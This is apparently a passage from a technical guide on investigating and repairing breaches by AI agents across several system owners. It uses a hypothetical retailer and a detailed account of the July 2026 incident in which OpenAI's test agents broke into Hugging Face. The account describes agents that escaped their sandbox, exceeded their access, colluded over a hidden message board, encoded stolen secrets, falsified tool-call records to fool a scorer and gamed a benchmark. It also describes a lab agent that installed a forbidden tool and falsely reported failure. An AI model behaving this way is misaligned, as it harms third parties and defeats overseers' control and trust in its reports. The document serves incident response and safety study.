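Joining the owners' records assumes that responders can get them. If one owner refuses to share its logs, the amount of evidence lost depends on which logs that owner holds. In the simulated intrusions of *APTInvestBench*, logs from the machines alone could prove 85.3% of attack actions, compared with only 37.3% for network logs alone.

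An owner may have no right to hand over its logs. The ticketing vendor's logs may contain other customers' data, and the payment company may hold records in a country with different privacy rules. The retailer's contract may entitle it only to the standard audit log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers of AI models have no standard way to disclose evidence to investigators, and that there is little research on keeping a reliable record of custody when evidence passes between organisations. The response team may also lack anyone with the authority to ask for the logs. Finance holds the retailer's contract with the payment company, so a request from the database team could go unanswered.

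An owner who is willing to help may still send unusable records, such as a spreadsheet with local times and no request identifiers. Responders should ask for the original fields, the time zone, the clock's known error and the meaning of each column. They should also ask what the owner removed before sending the records.

Some owners will hesitate to share logs that could show they were at fault, but they may accept a narrower request. The retailer can send the ticketing vendor a list of request IDs and account names, and ask it to search its logs and return only the matching entries. This protects other customers, but the retailer has to trust a search it didn't run, so the reply should include the exact search terms, the period covered and the oldest entry still in the log.

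Hashing customer numbers before sharing them gives less protection than it seems to. Anyone who knows the format can hash every possible customer number and compare the results, which takes a computer moments for 50,000 customers. A keyed hash prevents this as long as outsiders don't have the key, but owners who want to match their records must share the key.

If the ticketing vendor still refuses and no other record narrows the search, the possible scope for tickets remains all 20,000.

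## How two companies reconstructed the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know that its agents had broken into another company. On July 20, the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. Outsiders were still finding new evidence in September.

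The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. In its late August technical report, OpenAI says that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and that the research model did most of the work.

### The owners involved

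The agents also passed through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, and an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They compromised Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that OpenAI used to give them software packages.

| Party | What it was responsible for | Evidence it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents, their test environment and its own copy of Artifactory | Transcripts, messages between agents, security alerts |
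| Hugging Face | The production systems the agents entered | Logs from its dataset-processing machines and its API |
| A Modal customer | A public web application that the agents took over and used as a base | Logs the agents left there |
| A user of Organization 1 | An account where the agents kept tools and stolen credentials | The stored files |
| JFrog | The Artifactory software, but not OpenAI's copy of it | Knowledge of the software's flaws |

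Modal says that nobody compromised its platform, and OpenAI agrees that the agents took over only the customer's application. The owner of that application was harder to identify. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it carried the name of CyberGym, another security benchmark, but that an unknown third party had set it up. On July 30 Hugging Face corrected its account of who had deployed it. An investigator who relied on the application's name could easily have contacted the wrong people.

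The agents used an Organization 1 user's account from July 9 to July 13 with a credential that had been exposed on the internet. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected anything else at Organization 1. A storage platform's operator normally holds the access logs, but only the account's user can say which files are their own, so an investigator may need information from both.

JFrog couldn't investigate what had happened inside OpenAI, because OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, but it could fix the software for everyone else who used it. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a blog post named after Hugging Face's own account.

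### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It covers the period from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13 and sorts about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

The record of these actions came from logs that the agents left in the Modal customer's application. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while working to stop the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own dataset-processing machines and API, much as the retailer matched a transcript with database statements.

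Without those outside logs, Hugging Face would have missed the beginning of the intrusion. The animated replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* gives a total of 17,613 actions, which is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. Of these, 4,914 took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, according to the daily figures in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face's production logs could have shown few of those early actions, if any.

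The number of actions is a poor measure of harm because most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agents ran all destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates them. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents read one object that contained 136 keys. For scoping, the successful read matters more than the refusals.

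Hugging Face's first public statement, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, credited a system that uses language models to sort security alerts with spotting the intrusion. The later timeline showed that several security tools had produced signals, noze reports, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. The agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

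#### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log because it contained too many actions to read by hand. It first tried leading models through their providers' commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable.

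Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs weren't sent to another company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

#### What decoding added

The agents had encoded or encrypted much of what they sent, so an ordinary text search of the logs couldn't find all the stolen secrets. According to noze, it found only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the encoding. A team relying on the text search would have left the other 75% working.

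That is a good argument for replacing every credential an intruder could have reached, without waiting for proof that it took each one. Hugging Face had begun a broader precautionary replacement by July 16. The company says it deciphered most of the encrypted material, so the count of exposed secrets may still be too low.

### The match on July 20

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it said it didn't know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken its data.

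On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in a chain of events separate from the one that led to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. They had not yet connected the activity to Hugging Face.

Responders made the connection through the Organization 1 account, which they had identified as a place where the agents stored material. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, gives the same sequence, based on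 a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

Each of these matches is a correlation key, but some are stronger evidence than others. Matching credentials alone would have left some doubt, because the agents had collected Hugging Face tokens that were already public, and another thief could have picked up the same ones. OpenAI says only that the credentials made it "possible" that the two incidents were the same. An unrelated intruder's records would be much less likely to contain the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account.

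A short list of hostnames, outside accounts and stolen credentials was enough to make the link, so neither company needed the other's full logs. OpenAI doesn't say whether Hugging Face had already found the hostname when the companies spoke on July 17. If Hugging Face had, comparing lists that day might have revealed the connection before the agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19. But a company investigating an intrusion has good reason to be careful about what it tells a customer, and neither company had grounds to suspect OpenAI.

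### How the stated scope changed

Hugging Face and OpenAI revised their public statements several times over about six weeks. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* preserves the original wording of the July 27 timeline, and Schneier quotes the corrected version.

| Date | Company | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | A limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials; effects on customers not yet known |
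| July 27 | Hugging Face | Benchmark solutions in five customer datasets, plus records of searches on the dataset server |
| July 30 | Hugging Face | Five customer datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks |
| August 5 | OpenAI | Related agent activity since May, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Late August | OpenAI | Code run on 41 Hugging Face workers, four private code repositories downloaded, and limited internal data accessed |

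The July 30 correction weakened Hugging Face's earlier claim that the five datasets contained solutions. Dubach notes that Hugging Face doesn't claim to have verified that every file was an answer key, and argues that corrections like this are a sign of honest reporting as long as the company dates them. The five datasets are only the customer content that Hugging Face identified, not the whole intrusion.

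Hugging Face also corrected how long the incident lasted. The agents' campaign took about four and a half days, of which they spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The relevant period for OpenAI was far longer, because the earliest confirmed case in 2026 of an agent writing a file to Artifactory dates from April 20. A log that keeps entries for 30 days would have lost that record two months before the July investigation began.

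### The final findings

OpenAI confirmed that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. It also confirmed that they obtained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and created a program with high privileges in another. OpenAI identified additional workers from results they sent back to the agents, so a worker that sent nothing back could be missing from the final count.

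OpenAI reports that the agents listed every code repository that one compromised Hugging Face application could access but downloaded only four, so the confirmed scope was smaller than the reach.

The exposure of customer data is described as limited because the agents accessed a small number of datasets, though some of what they took was large. They took a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. In other cases they took very little, such as ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models.

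Hugging Face says network flow records rule out bulk extraction from its internal database, according to noze. OpenAI reports that the agents' software sent out small sets of database results. Hugging Face's finding covers only the database, and OpenAI's table of events describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud storage on July 13. The evidence therefore does not support the broader claim that there was no bulk data theft.

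The companies' accounts of the source code differ. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository on July 13, proposed the change for review and triggered an automated test. Somebody then closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and none of the change went into a release. The accounts are compatible if Hugging Face meant that nothing unauthorized remained or reached users, and Dubach does describe Hugging Face's finding as being about software that "shipped". But the agents had write access and used it, so it would be wrong to state in a notice that they had changed nothing.

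The timelines are harder to reconcile on when the agents got administrator access to the Modal customer's application. Hugging Face's reconstruction shows them running a command with administrator rights there at 04:01 UTC on July 9. The earliest code execution that OpenAI confirmed there was at 08:30, and the earliest administrator access was at 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the application, which may explain why its time is earlier. OpenAI's table also shows an agent sharing instructions for getting into the application at 03:32, which makes 04:01 plausible. A search for other effects should start from 04:01.

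OpenAI also had to establish the blast radius within its own systems. On July 19 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring. Agents running on yet another unreleased model had regained administrator access to Artifactory that day with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

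### The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let three outside researchers study why the agents behaved as they did. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR's standard policy barred payment from OpenAI, but the researchers accepted free credits for running its models.

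Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hundreds of agents were leaving each other instructions, results and credentials on a message board, which explains how they kept rebuilding their tools each time they started in a fresh environment. Hugging Face couldn't have worked this out from its own logs, and its timeline describes a single agent doing the rebuilding. On July 10 one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the board, which made them available to all the others, so stopping the agent that found them would have achieved little.

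Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the agents' main motive as stealing the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had impossible tasks and had already found a way to produce the expected answers. The motive matters for scoping because an investigator who expects a search for solutions will concentrate on benchmark datasets, while information about scoring could also be in source code, internal messages or records of earlier test runs.

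#### What the researchers could and couldn't check

The investigation drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. It officially covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It excluded the events in training in May, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's handling of the incident.

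OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts only for the third visit, on August 15 and 16, after the researchers had used their second private report to point out gaps in the earlier transcripts. They then had ten days before publication, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The published report therefore shouldn't be used to establish that an agent did nothing else.

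Each transcript was very long, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They spent about $400,000 in model credits. The approximate figures, such as the share of messages concerning the attack, depend on this automated sorting. The central finding, that hundreds of agents worked together, would hold even if there were many sorting errors.

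False records are a bigger problem for anyone scoping a breach. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, at least one recorded tool call differed from the command the agent had run. If that rate applies to all 1,300, about 90 transcripts contain a false entry. Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale cases, and the reasoning they read suggested that the false entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But anyone who needs to know whether a particular command ran at Hugging Face still has to check Hugging Face's logs.

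In its own, more reassuring report, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its scorers or monitors. Both findings could be right if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the researchers received. OpenAI doesn't mention the 7%, so the two reports don't settle whether this is the case.

OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it commented on the report's tone and emphasis. The researchers say no undisclosed redaction was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to check its claims, so readers can't simply treat the two reports as confirming each other.

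### Evidence that neither company held

The agents used public websites to store and transfer data, so some of the evidence was available to anyone who found it. The security company HiddenLayer identified two public repositories that the agents had used this way. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools, output from their commands and stolen files with their contents largely intact.

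A larger collection surfaced in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* followed chains of shortened web links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' material. These pieces are fragments of scripts and data, so their number can't be compared with the 17,600 actions. The links had been public for more than two months and contained Hugging Face keys and other sensitive data.

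Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had cancelled the keys in July. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list of links. It said the contents duplicated material it already had, which would mean that the discovery didn't add to what the agents are confirmed to have taken. The discovery does increase the number of people who may have seen the material, because anyone could have opened the links. Cancelling the keys made the exposed copies useless, but there is no similar way to disable an exposed file.

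The discovery also began with Parse, a system owner that isn't in the table above. Three of the researchers work at the startup, and they learned on September 11 that OpenAI agents had tried to use its product in June. Investigators who questioned only the five known parties would have had no reason to ask Parse.

### Earlier warnings, and who could stop the tests

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed.

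On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The alert may have looked less serious than it was because an agent taking a hacking test might be expected to scan a network.

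Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorized user account and other changes that amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

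This was a competent response to a compromised server, but the same kinds of agents then went back to the same kinds of impossible task with a repaired copy of Artifactory. OpenAI says that in early July the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders had identified the message board on June 27, so somebody in the company knew about it for more than a week without the information reaching the people who could have ordered a wider response.

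OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. It now plans to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, to its existing incident plan. The procedure will set out which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who makes the main decisions:

- pausing or ending the affected activity
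- isolating systems and imposing other containment measures
- coordinating notices to affected parties
- approving the return to normal operation

The most concrete change is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. These alerts come from the system that monitors the models' reasoning, and they now page staff at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

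OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. An earlier alert wouldn't have been enough by itself, since responders received the June 27 alert and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than better detection does.

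OpenAI has published which kinds of decisions need an owner but hasn't named the role responsible for each. Its changes also apply only to its own staff and systems. OpenAI can now stop its agents faster, but it can't search Hugging Face's records itself or order a Modal customer to preserve logs. Dubach recommends that the person in charge of an incident have a tested way to contact an affected third party, which would have helped on July 17. The two companies did speak that day, but they discussed whether OpenAI was a victim.

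## Following the effects onward and undoing them

The refund agent stopped at 10:40, but programs and people went on using what it had left behind. The retailer's responders find several effects:

- The agent had saved the records of the 1,200 customers it read as a file in file storage. A scheduled job that sends new files from that folder to a marketing vendor sent this one too, which adds a fifth system owner.
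- It had changed 10 orders, marking some of them as returned. The retailer's payout program, which the agent had no access to, read those orders and issued six refunds.
- It had replied to tickets, and customers had read the replies.
- It had saved a false note about refund policy in a memory store that other agents search.

The payout program's own log lists all six refunds, so nobody issued them with the copied payment key.

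An agent may also leave behind accounts, keys or other material that lets a later agent back in, as happened with OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. A provenance graph can trace such effects forward, but only through systems that recorded them.

### Which data to mark

Responders need to label which data was exposed and which was altered. Data is exposed if the agent read it or if it is a copy of exposed data. Data is altered if the agent wrote it, or if a later transaction wrote it after reading altered data. (A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database carries out as a whole or not at all.) The retailer uses the "exposed" label to decide whom to tell and the "altered" label to decide what to repair.

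Write $M$ for the set of altered items, which starts with the orders the agent changed. Responders then go through the later transactions in order. If transaction $i$ reads the items $R_i$ and writes the items $W_i$, then

$$M \leftarrow \begin{cases} M \cup W_i & \text{if } R_i \cap M \neq \varnothing \\ M \setminus W_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line removes an item from the set when a transaction replaces its value without having read anything altered. One order shows how this works:

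| Time | Transaction | Reads | Writes | Altered items afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The agent marks the order as returned | Nothing altered | Order | Order |
| 10:50 | The stock program adds the item back to stock | Order | Stock level | Order, stock level |
| 11:10 | An employee counts the shelf and enters the result | Nothing altered | Stock level | Order |
| 11:20 | The purchasing program reorders the item | Stock level | Purchase order | Order |

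The purchase order is sound because the purchasing program used the employee's count.

A single label for everything the agent touched soon covers most of the business. Suppose the retailer labels the 1,200 customer records that the agent read. The next hourly report draws on all 50,000 customer records, so it gets the label too. The purchasing program uses the report, so the label spreads to every purchase order and then to every stock level that depends on those purchases. All of this data now carries the label, even though the agent's reading made none of it wrong.

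Even the correct rule marks too many items, because a transaction can read an altered value and still produce the right result. For example, if a program flags an order for review when it is late or returned, a late order gets the flag regardless of what the agent wrote about returns. A mark therefore means that somebody should check the item.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected wrong facts in the memory of a simulated supply-chain assistant, then checked the conclusions the assistant had built on them. Only about a quarter of those conclusions needed repair, but a separate test showed that leaving outdated ones in place made later answers less accurate. Answers were right 90.7% of the time with an outdated conclusion still in memory, and 99.6% once the researchers removed it.

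They also had a language model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these records captured about half of all dependencies. Across all lengths, tracing the recorded links found at least 95% of the wrong conclusions, whereas tracing a random selection of the same size found about two-thirds.

This could save a lot of repair work, but it wouldn't be the right basis for clearing a memory store after an attack.

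The tests used wrong facts and yes-or-no conclusions, not planted instructions. Someone also has to record the supporting memories before the breach. On lookup tasks where each step depended on the one before, almost nothing could be left out.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which first withdraws every dependent memory and then restores only those that pass a check. This suits the refund agent's false note, because a planted instruction can steer another agent even if the conclusions drawn from it so far are right. The method assumes a complete record of which memories influenced which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends keeping that record by storing with each memory where it came from and what later used it.

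### Repairing a database without restoring a backup

The simplest repair is to restore last night's backup, but this also discards valid work. Lomet, Vagena and Barga point out that people must then resubmit many good transactions, often by hand. The retailer would lose every order customers had placed since the backup.

In 2002, Ammann, Jajodia and Liu published a more selective method:

1. Somebody identifies the malicious transactions.
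2. The repair program reads the log forward from the first of them. It marks a transaction as dependent if it read a value that a malicious transaction wrote and nobody had since replaced.
3. It also marks transactions that depend on the marked ones, and so on down the chain.
4. It undoes the malicious and dependent transactions and keeps the rest.

Their first algorithms require the database to stop accepting new work during the repair, while later ones let new transactions run alongside it.

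The method depends on knowing what each transaction read, but ordinary database logs mostly record writes. Ammann and colleagues suggested analysing the programs in advance to learn what each kind of transaction reads. This can work for the conventional programs that ran after the agent, which are the ones that matter at this stage, but not for an agent that makes up its queries as it goes. The method also can't trace an effect that spreads when an employee reads an altered order and types the figure into another system.

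The retailer's database team has a statement log, so it can rerun the logged queries on a restored copy to see which ones returned the changed orders. It finds that 14 later transactions read those orders. Nine of them wrote nothing, so there is nothing to undo in the database, although a support employee who saw "returned" on an order may have promised the customer a refund. The other five wrote new data: one run of the payout program, one hourly report and three stock updates. Nothing has read that data yet.

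The team can undo the three stock updates and the report, then run them again on the corrected orders. The payout program's transaction recorded six orders as refunded, and here the team has to settle the payments first and then make the database match them. If it simply undid the transaction, the database would show those orders as not refunded while the money was still on its way, and a customer could get a second refund.

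### Aire and repair across several owners

Aire, a research system from MIT, extends selective repair to web services with different owners. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, designed it so that the owners don't have to trust a central coordinator. It works as follows:

1. Each service logs its requests, responses and database queries, and the services exchange an identifier for every request and response.
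2. An administrator finds the request that started the attack and tells Aire to cancel it.
3. Aire rolls back the data that the request changed and reruns only the later requests that the change affected.
4. If the rerun shows that the service sent something wrong to another service, Aire sends that service a repair message. The message can replace or delete an earlier request, add a missing one, or correct an earlier response.
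5. The receiving service checks that the sender is allowed to ask for the repair, then repairs its own data in the same way.

Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attacks that had spread between services in this way, so they staged four to test their recovery system, Aire. In one, a mistake in a login service let an attacker join a question forum as somebody else and post code, which the forum copied to a code-sharing site. Aire removed the attacker's changes from all three services, and the forum had to rerun only 105 of its 2,196 requests. Aire couldn't recall a summary email that the forum had already sent, so it gave the forum's administrator a corrected version. The forum used 19% to 30% more processor time with Aire than without it.

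Aire doesn't need every service to be available at once. When the researchers took the code-sharing site offline, the other two services repaired themselves and the site was repaired later. However, every affected service has to run Aire and still have its logs, and the attacker must not have taken over the underlying software. The retailer can't make the payment company or the marketing vendor install Aire.

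Aire also needs reruns to be repeatable. It records sources of randomness in ordinary programs and replays them, but a language model given corrected text may take entirely different actions. If one of the affected services were an agent, rerunning it could create new effects instead of removing old ones. Aire also can't undo a read, so it couldn't recover the customer data the vendor has already received.

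### What agent rollback systems can undo

Recent agent systems can reverse some of an agent's own actions, but they do much less about what other programs did afterwards. Even basic rollback is rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in only 27 of 435 works.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more complete systems for undoing an agent's actions. The system takes snapshots of the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for its local commands. For supported outside services, it records how to reverse each change, for example by saving the original values of database rows before the agent edits them. This added only 1% to 3% to the time agents took on administration tasks. Six of the nine earlier systems that Guo and colleagues compare restore nothing in outside services.

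Another approach pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs an agent's tool calls and runs the reversing tools if the task fails. The researchers tested it on a group booking in which the third flight always failed, so the system had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. SagaLLM, which relies on a language model to plan the reversals, succeeded in one of three runs with Gemini and none of three with GPT-5.4, though the RAC researchers had to modify its code to run it.

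Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and both models are now old. Cancelling two bookings immediately is also much easier than cleaning up a breach hours later. When RAC can't find a tool to undo another tool's actions, it assumes those actions have no side effects, but after a breach, responders should assume that they do.

Delaying outside effects avoids some of the work of undoing them. *Cordon* (2026) holds them back until the agent's whole transaction passes a check. Once the system has released an effect, it can only compensate for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that reversal also gets harder when several agents work on the same data, because undoing one agent's action may require changes to another's.

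None of these systems gives the retailer what Aire would, because the outside services don't pass repairs on. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services accept an identifier for each agent task, pass it to every service they call, and be able to revert everything done under it. The proposal is close to Aire's design and needs the same cooperation between owners.

### What the retailer can take back

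*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever makes the repair must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. The 10 orders meet the first two conditions, but the customer file fails the third because the marketing vendor has it.

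When exact restoration isn't possible, the retailer needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the original effect. Database researchers have studied compensating actions for decades. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* covers a range from ordinary undo to actions designed for one application.

| Effect | Who can act | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
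| 10 changed orders | Database team | Restore the earlier values, keeping any later corrections | Decisions that people based on them |
| 5 dependent transactions | Database team | Correct the records and rerun the report and stock updates | Copies of the old report |
| 4 pending refunds | Payment company, at finance's request | Cancel them | Messages telling customers to expect money |
| 2 completed refunds | Finance | Ask the customers to return the money | The loss, if they don't |
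| File of 1,200 customers | Cloud platform team and marketing vendor | Delete both copies and anything made from them | Whatever people at the vendor read |

Finance should first check whether any of the six customers was owed a refund anyway.

A compensating action can fail like any other action, and it may not reverse every consequence. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) gives the example that deleting a record doesn't retract a message somebody has already received. The retailer can send customers a correction, but they will still have read the first reply.

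If finance charges a customer to recover a refund and the request times out, sending it again could charge the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking what the service did before retrying. An idempotency identifier also helps, because a service that supports one treats repeated requests with the same identifier as a single request.

### The PocketOS deletion

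All of these repairs depend on a surviving record of the earlier state. PocketOS lost its recent records when the agent deleted its backups along with its production database. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that the agent had guessed that deleting the storage volume would affect only the test environment, and that Railway's software didn't prompt for confirmation.

Alger's article, published on May 1, doesn't cover how much data PocketOS eventually recovered or where that data came from. Restoring the last usable backup would still have left three months of changes to rebuild, perhaps from payment records, emails and customers' own files. The harm also reached companies that had never dealt with the agent. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

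Railway has since added delayed deletion, which gives an owner time to cancel a mistake. A backup that the agent's credentials can't delete would also protect against an agent that waits out the delay or overwrites the data instead.

### The order in which to revoke credentials

Responders need to cut off the agent before most of the repair, or it may damage the data again. But the repair needs access too. In one of the Aire tests, a service rejected the repair messages because the users' tokens had expired, and its data stayed damaged until a user supplied a new one. A sensible order for the retailer is:

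1. Stop the agent and revoke any credential that can create others, such as an administrator account. Otherwise, whoever holds it can replace the rest as fast as responders revoke them.
2. Revoke the credentials that can do the most harm, starting with the payment key.
3. Revoke everything else on the list of names, including tokens derived from Dana's and any accounts created during the breach.
4. Give the responders new credentials with only the rights they need for the repair. Using separate accounts also keeps their changes apart from the agent's in the logs.
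5. Delete the exposed copies of old credentials before issuing permanent replacements, so that nobody saves the new payment key in the same file.

The pending refunds are an exception because they may go through while the team works down this list. Finance should immediately ask the payment company to cancel them, by phone if revoking the key has cut off the usual connection. Responders should prepare the repair credentials in advance if they can do so without delaying the first step.

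### Checking the repair

A repair can remove everything the first search found and still be incomplete. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes this happening at a University of Cincinnati lab. The lab's main agent had acknowledged an instruction not to install a certain tool. Six hours later, the lab's head forwarded it an article about the tool for discussion, and the agent began installing the tool. Within twelve minutes it had added 107 skills, overwritten the registry of the lab's own 17, installed a package system-wide and tried to run a command as administrator. The machine blocked that command, and the lab's head told the agent to stop.

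About 18 hours later, a second agent reviewing the first one's work found and removed the package. It missed the rest, which was found only in a full review three days after the incident.

| | Before | After the agent stopped | After the first clean-up | After the full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill directories | 17 | 124 | 124 | 17 |
| Lab's own skills in the registry | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
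| Unauthorized package | Absent | Installed | Removed | Absent |

The first clean-up covered installed packages but not files or the registry. Comparing the skill directories with an earlier listing would have revealed the problem, since there were 124 instead of 17. The main agent reported that the installation had failed, which would have misled anyone who relied on its report. Cuadros built and ran the system and took part in the incident, but the counts come from logs and file comparisons.

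A repair can return a system to its earlier state and still destroy legitimate work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the row. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased every later edit. A safer repair program checks whether anyone has changed an item since the agent did, and leaves conflicts for a person to resolve.

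For the retailer, checking the repair involves several tasks:

- The database team compares the 10 orders with the backup and confirms that later orders and corrections are still there. It also searches again for transactions that read altered data while the repair was under way.
- Each system owner tries the revoked credentials and confirms that its system rejects them.
- Finance gets the final status of all six refunds from the payment company, because an accepted cancellation request may still fail.
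- The team running the other agents searches their memories for the false note and for summaries based on it.
- The marketing vendor confirms which copies it deleted, including backups and any mailing lists it made from the file, and sends the log of who opened them.

If the vendor has no log of who opened the file, the retailer can confirm that the file is gone but can't rule out that someone at the vendor read it.

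## Why divided ownership leaves accountability unclear

The refund agent's breach cost the retailer two completed refunds and sent 1,200 customers' records to a marketing vendor. It is unclear who is accountable, because organisations usually look for the owner of whichever system failed, and nearly every system in the example worked as its owner had set it up.

In *Beyond Shared Responsibility* (theCUBE Research, September 2026), Vellante and Case separate three senses of "responsible." Responsibility belongs to whoever performs a task or runs a control, accountability to whoever must answer for the result, and liability to whoever bears the cost under the law or a contract. The database team is responsible for the orders database, but that doesn't make it accountable for the refunds, and a contract could put the cost on another company.

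### Systems, boundaries and approved connections

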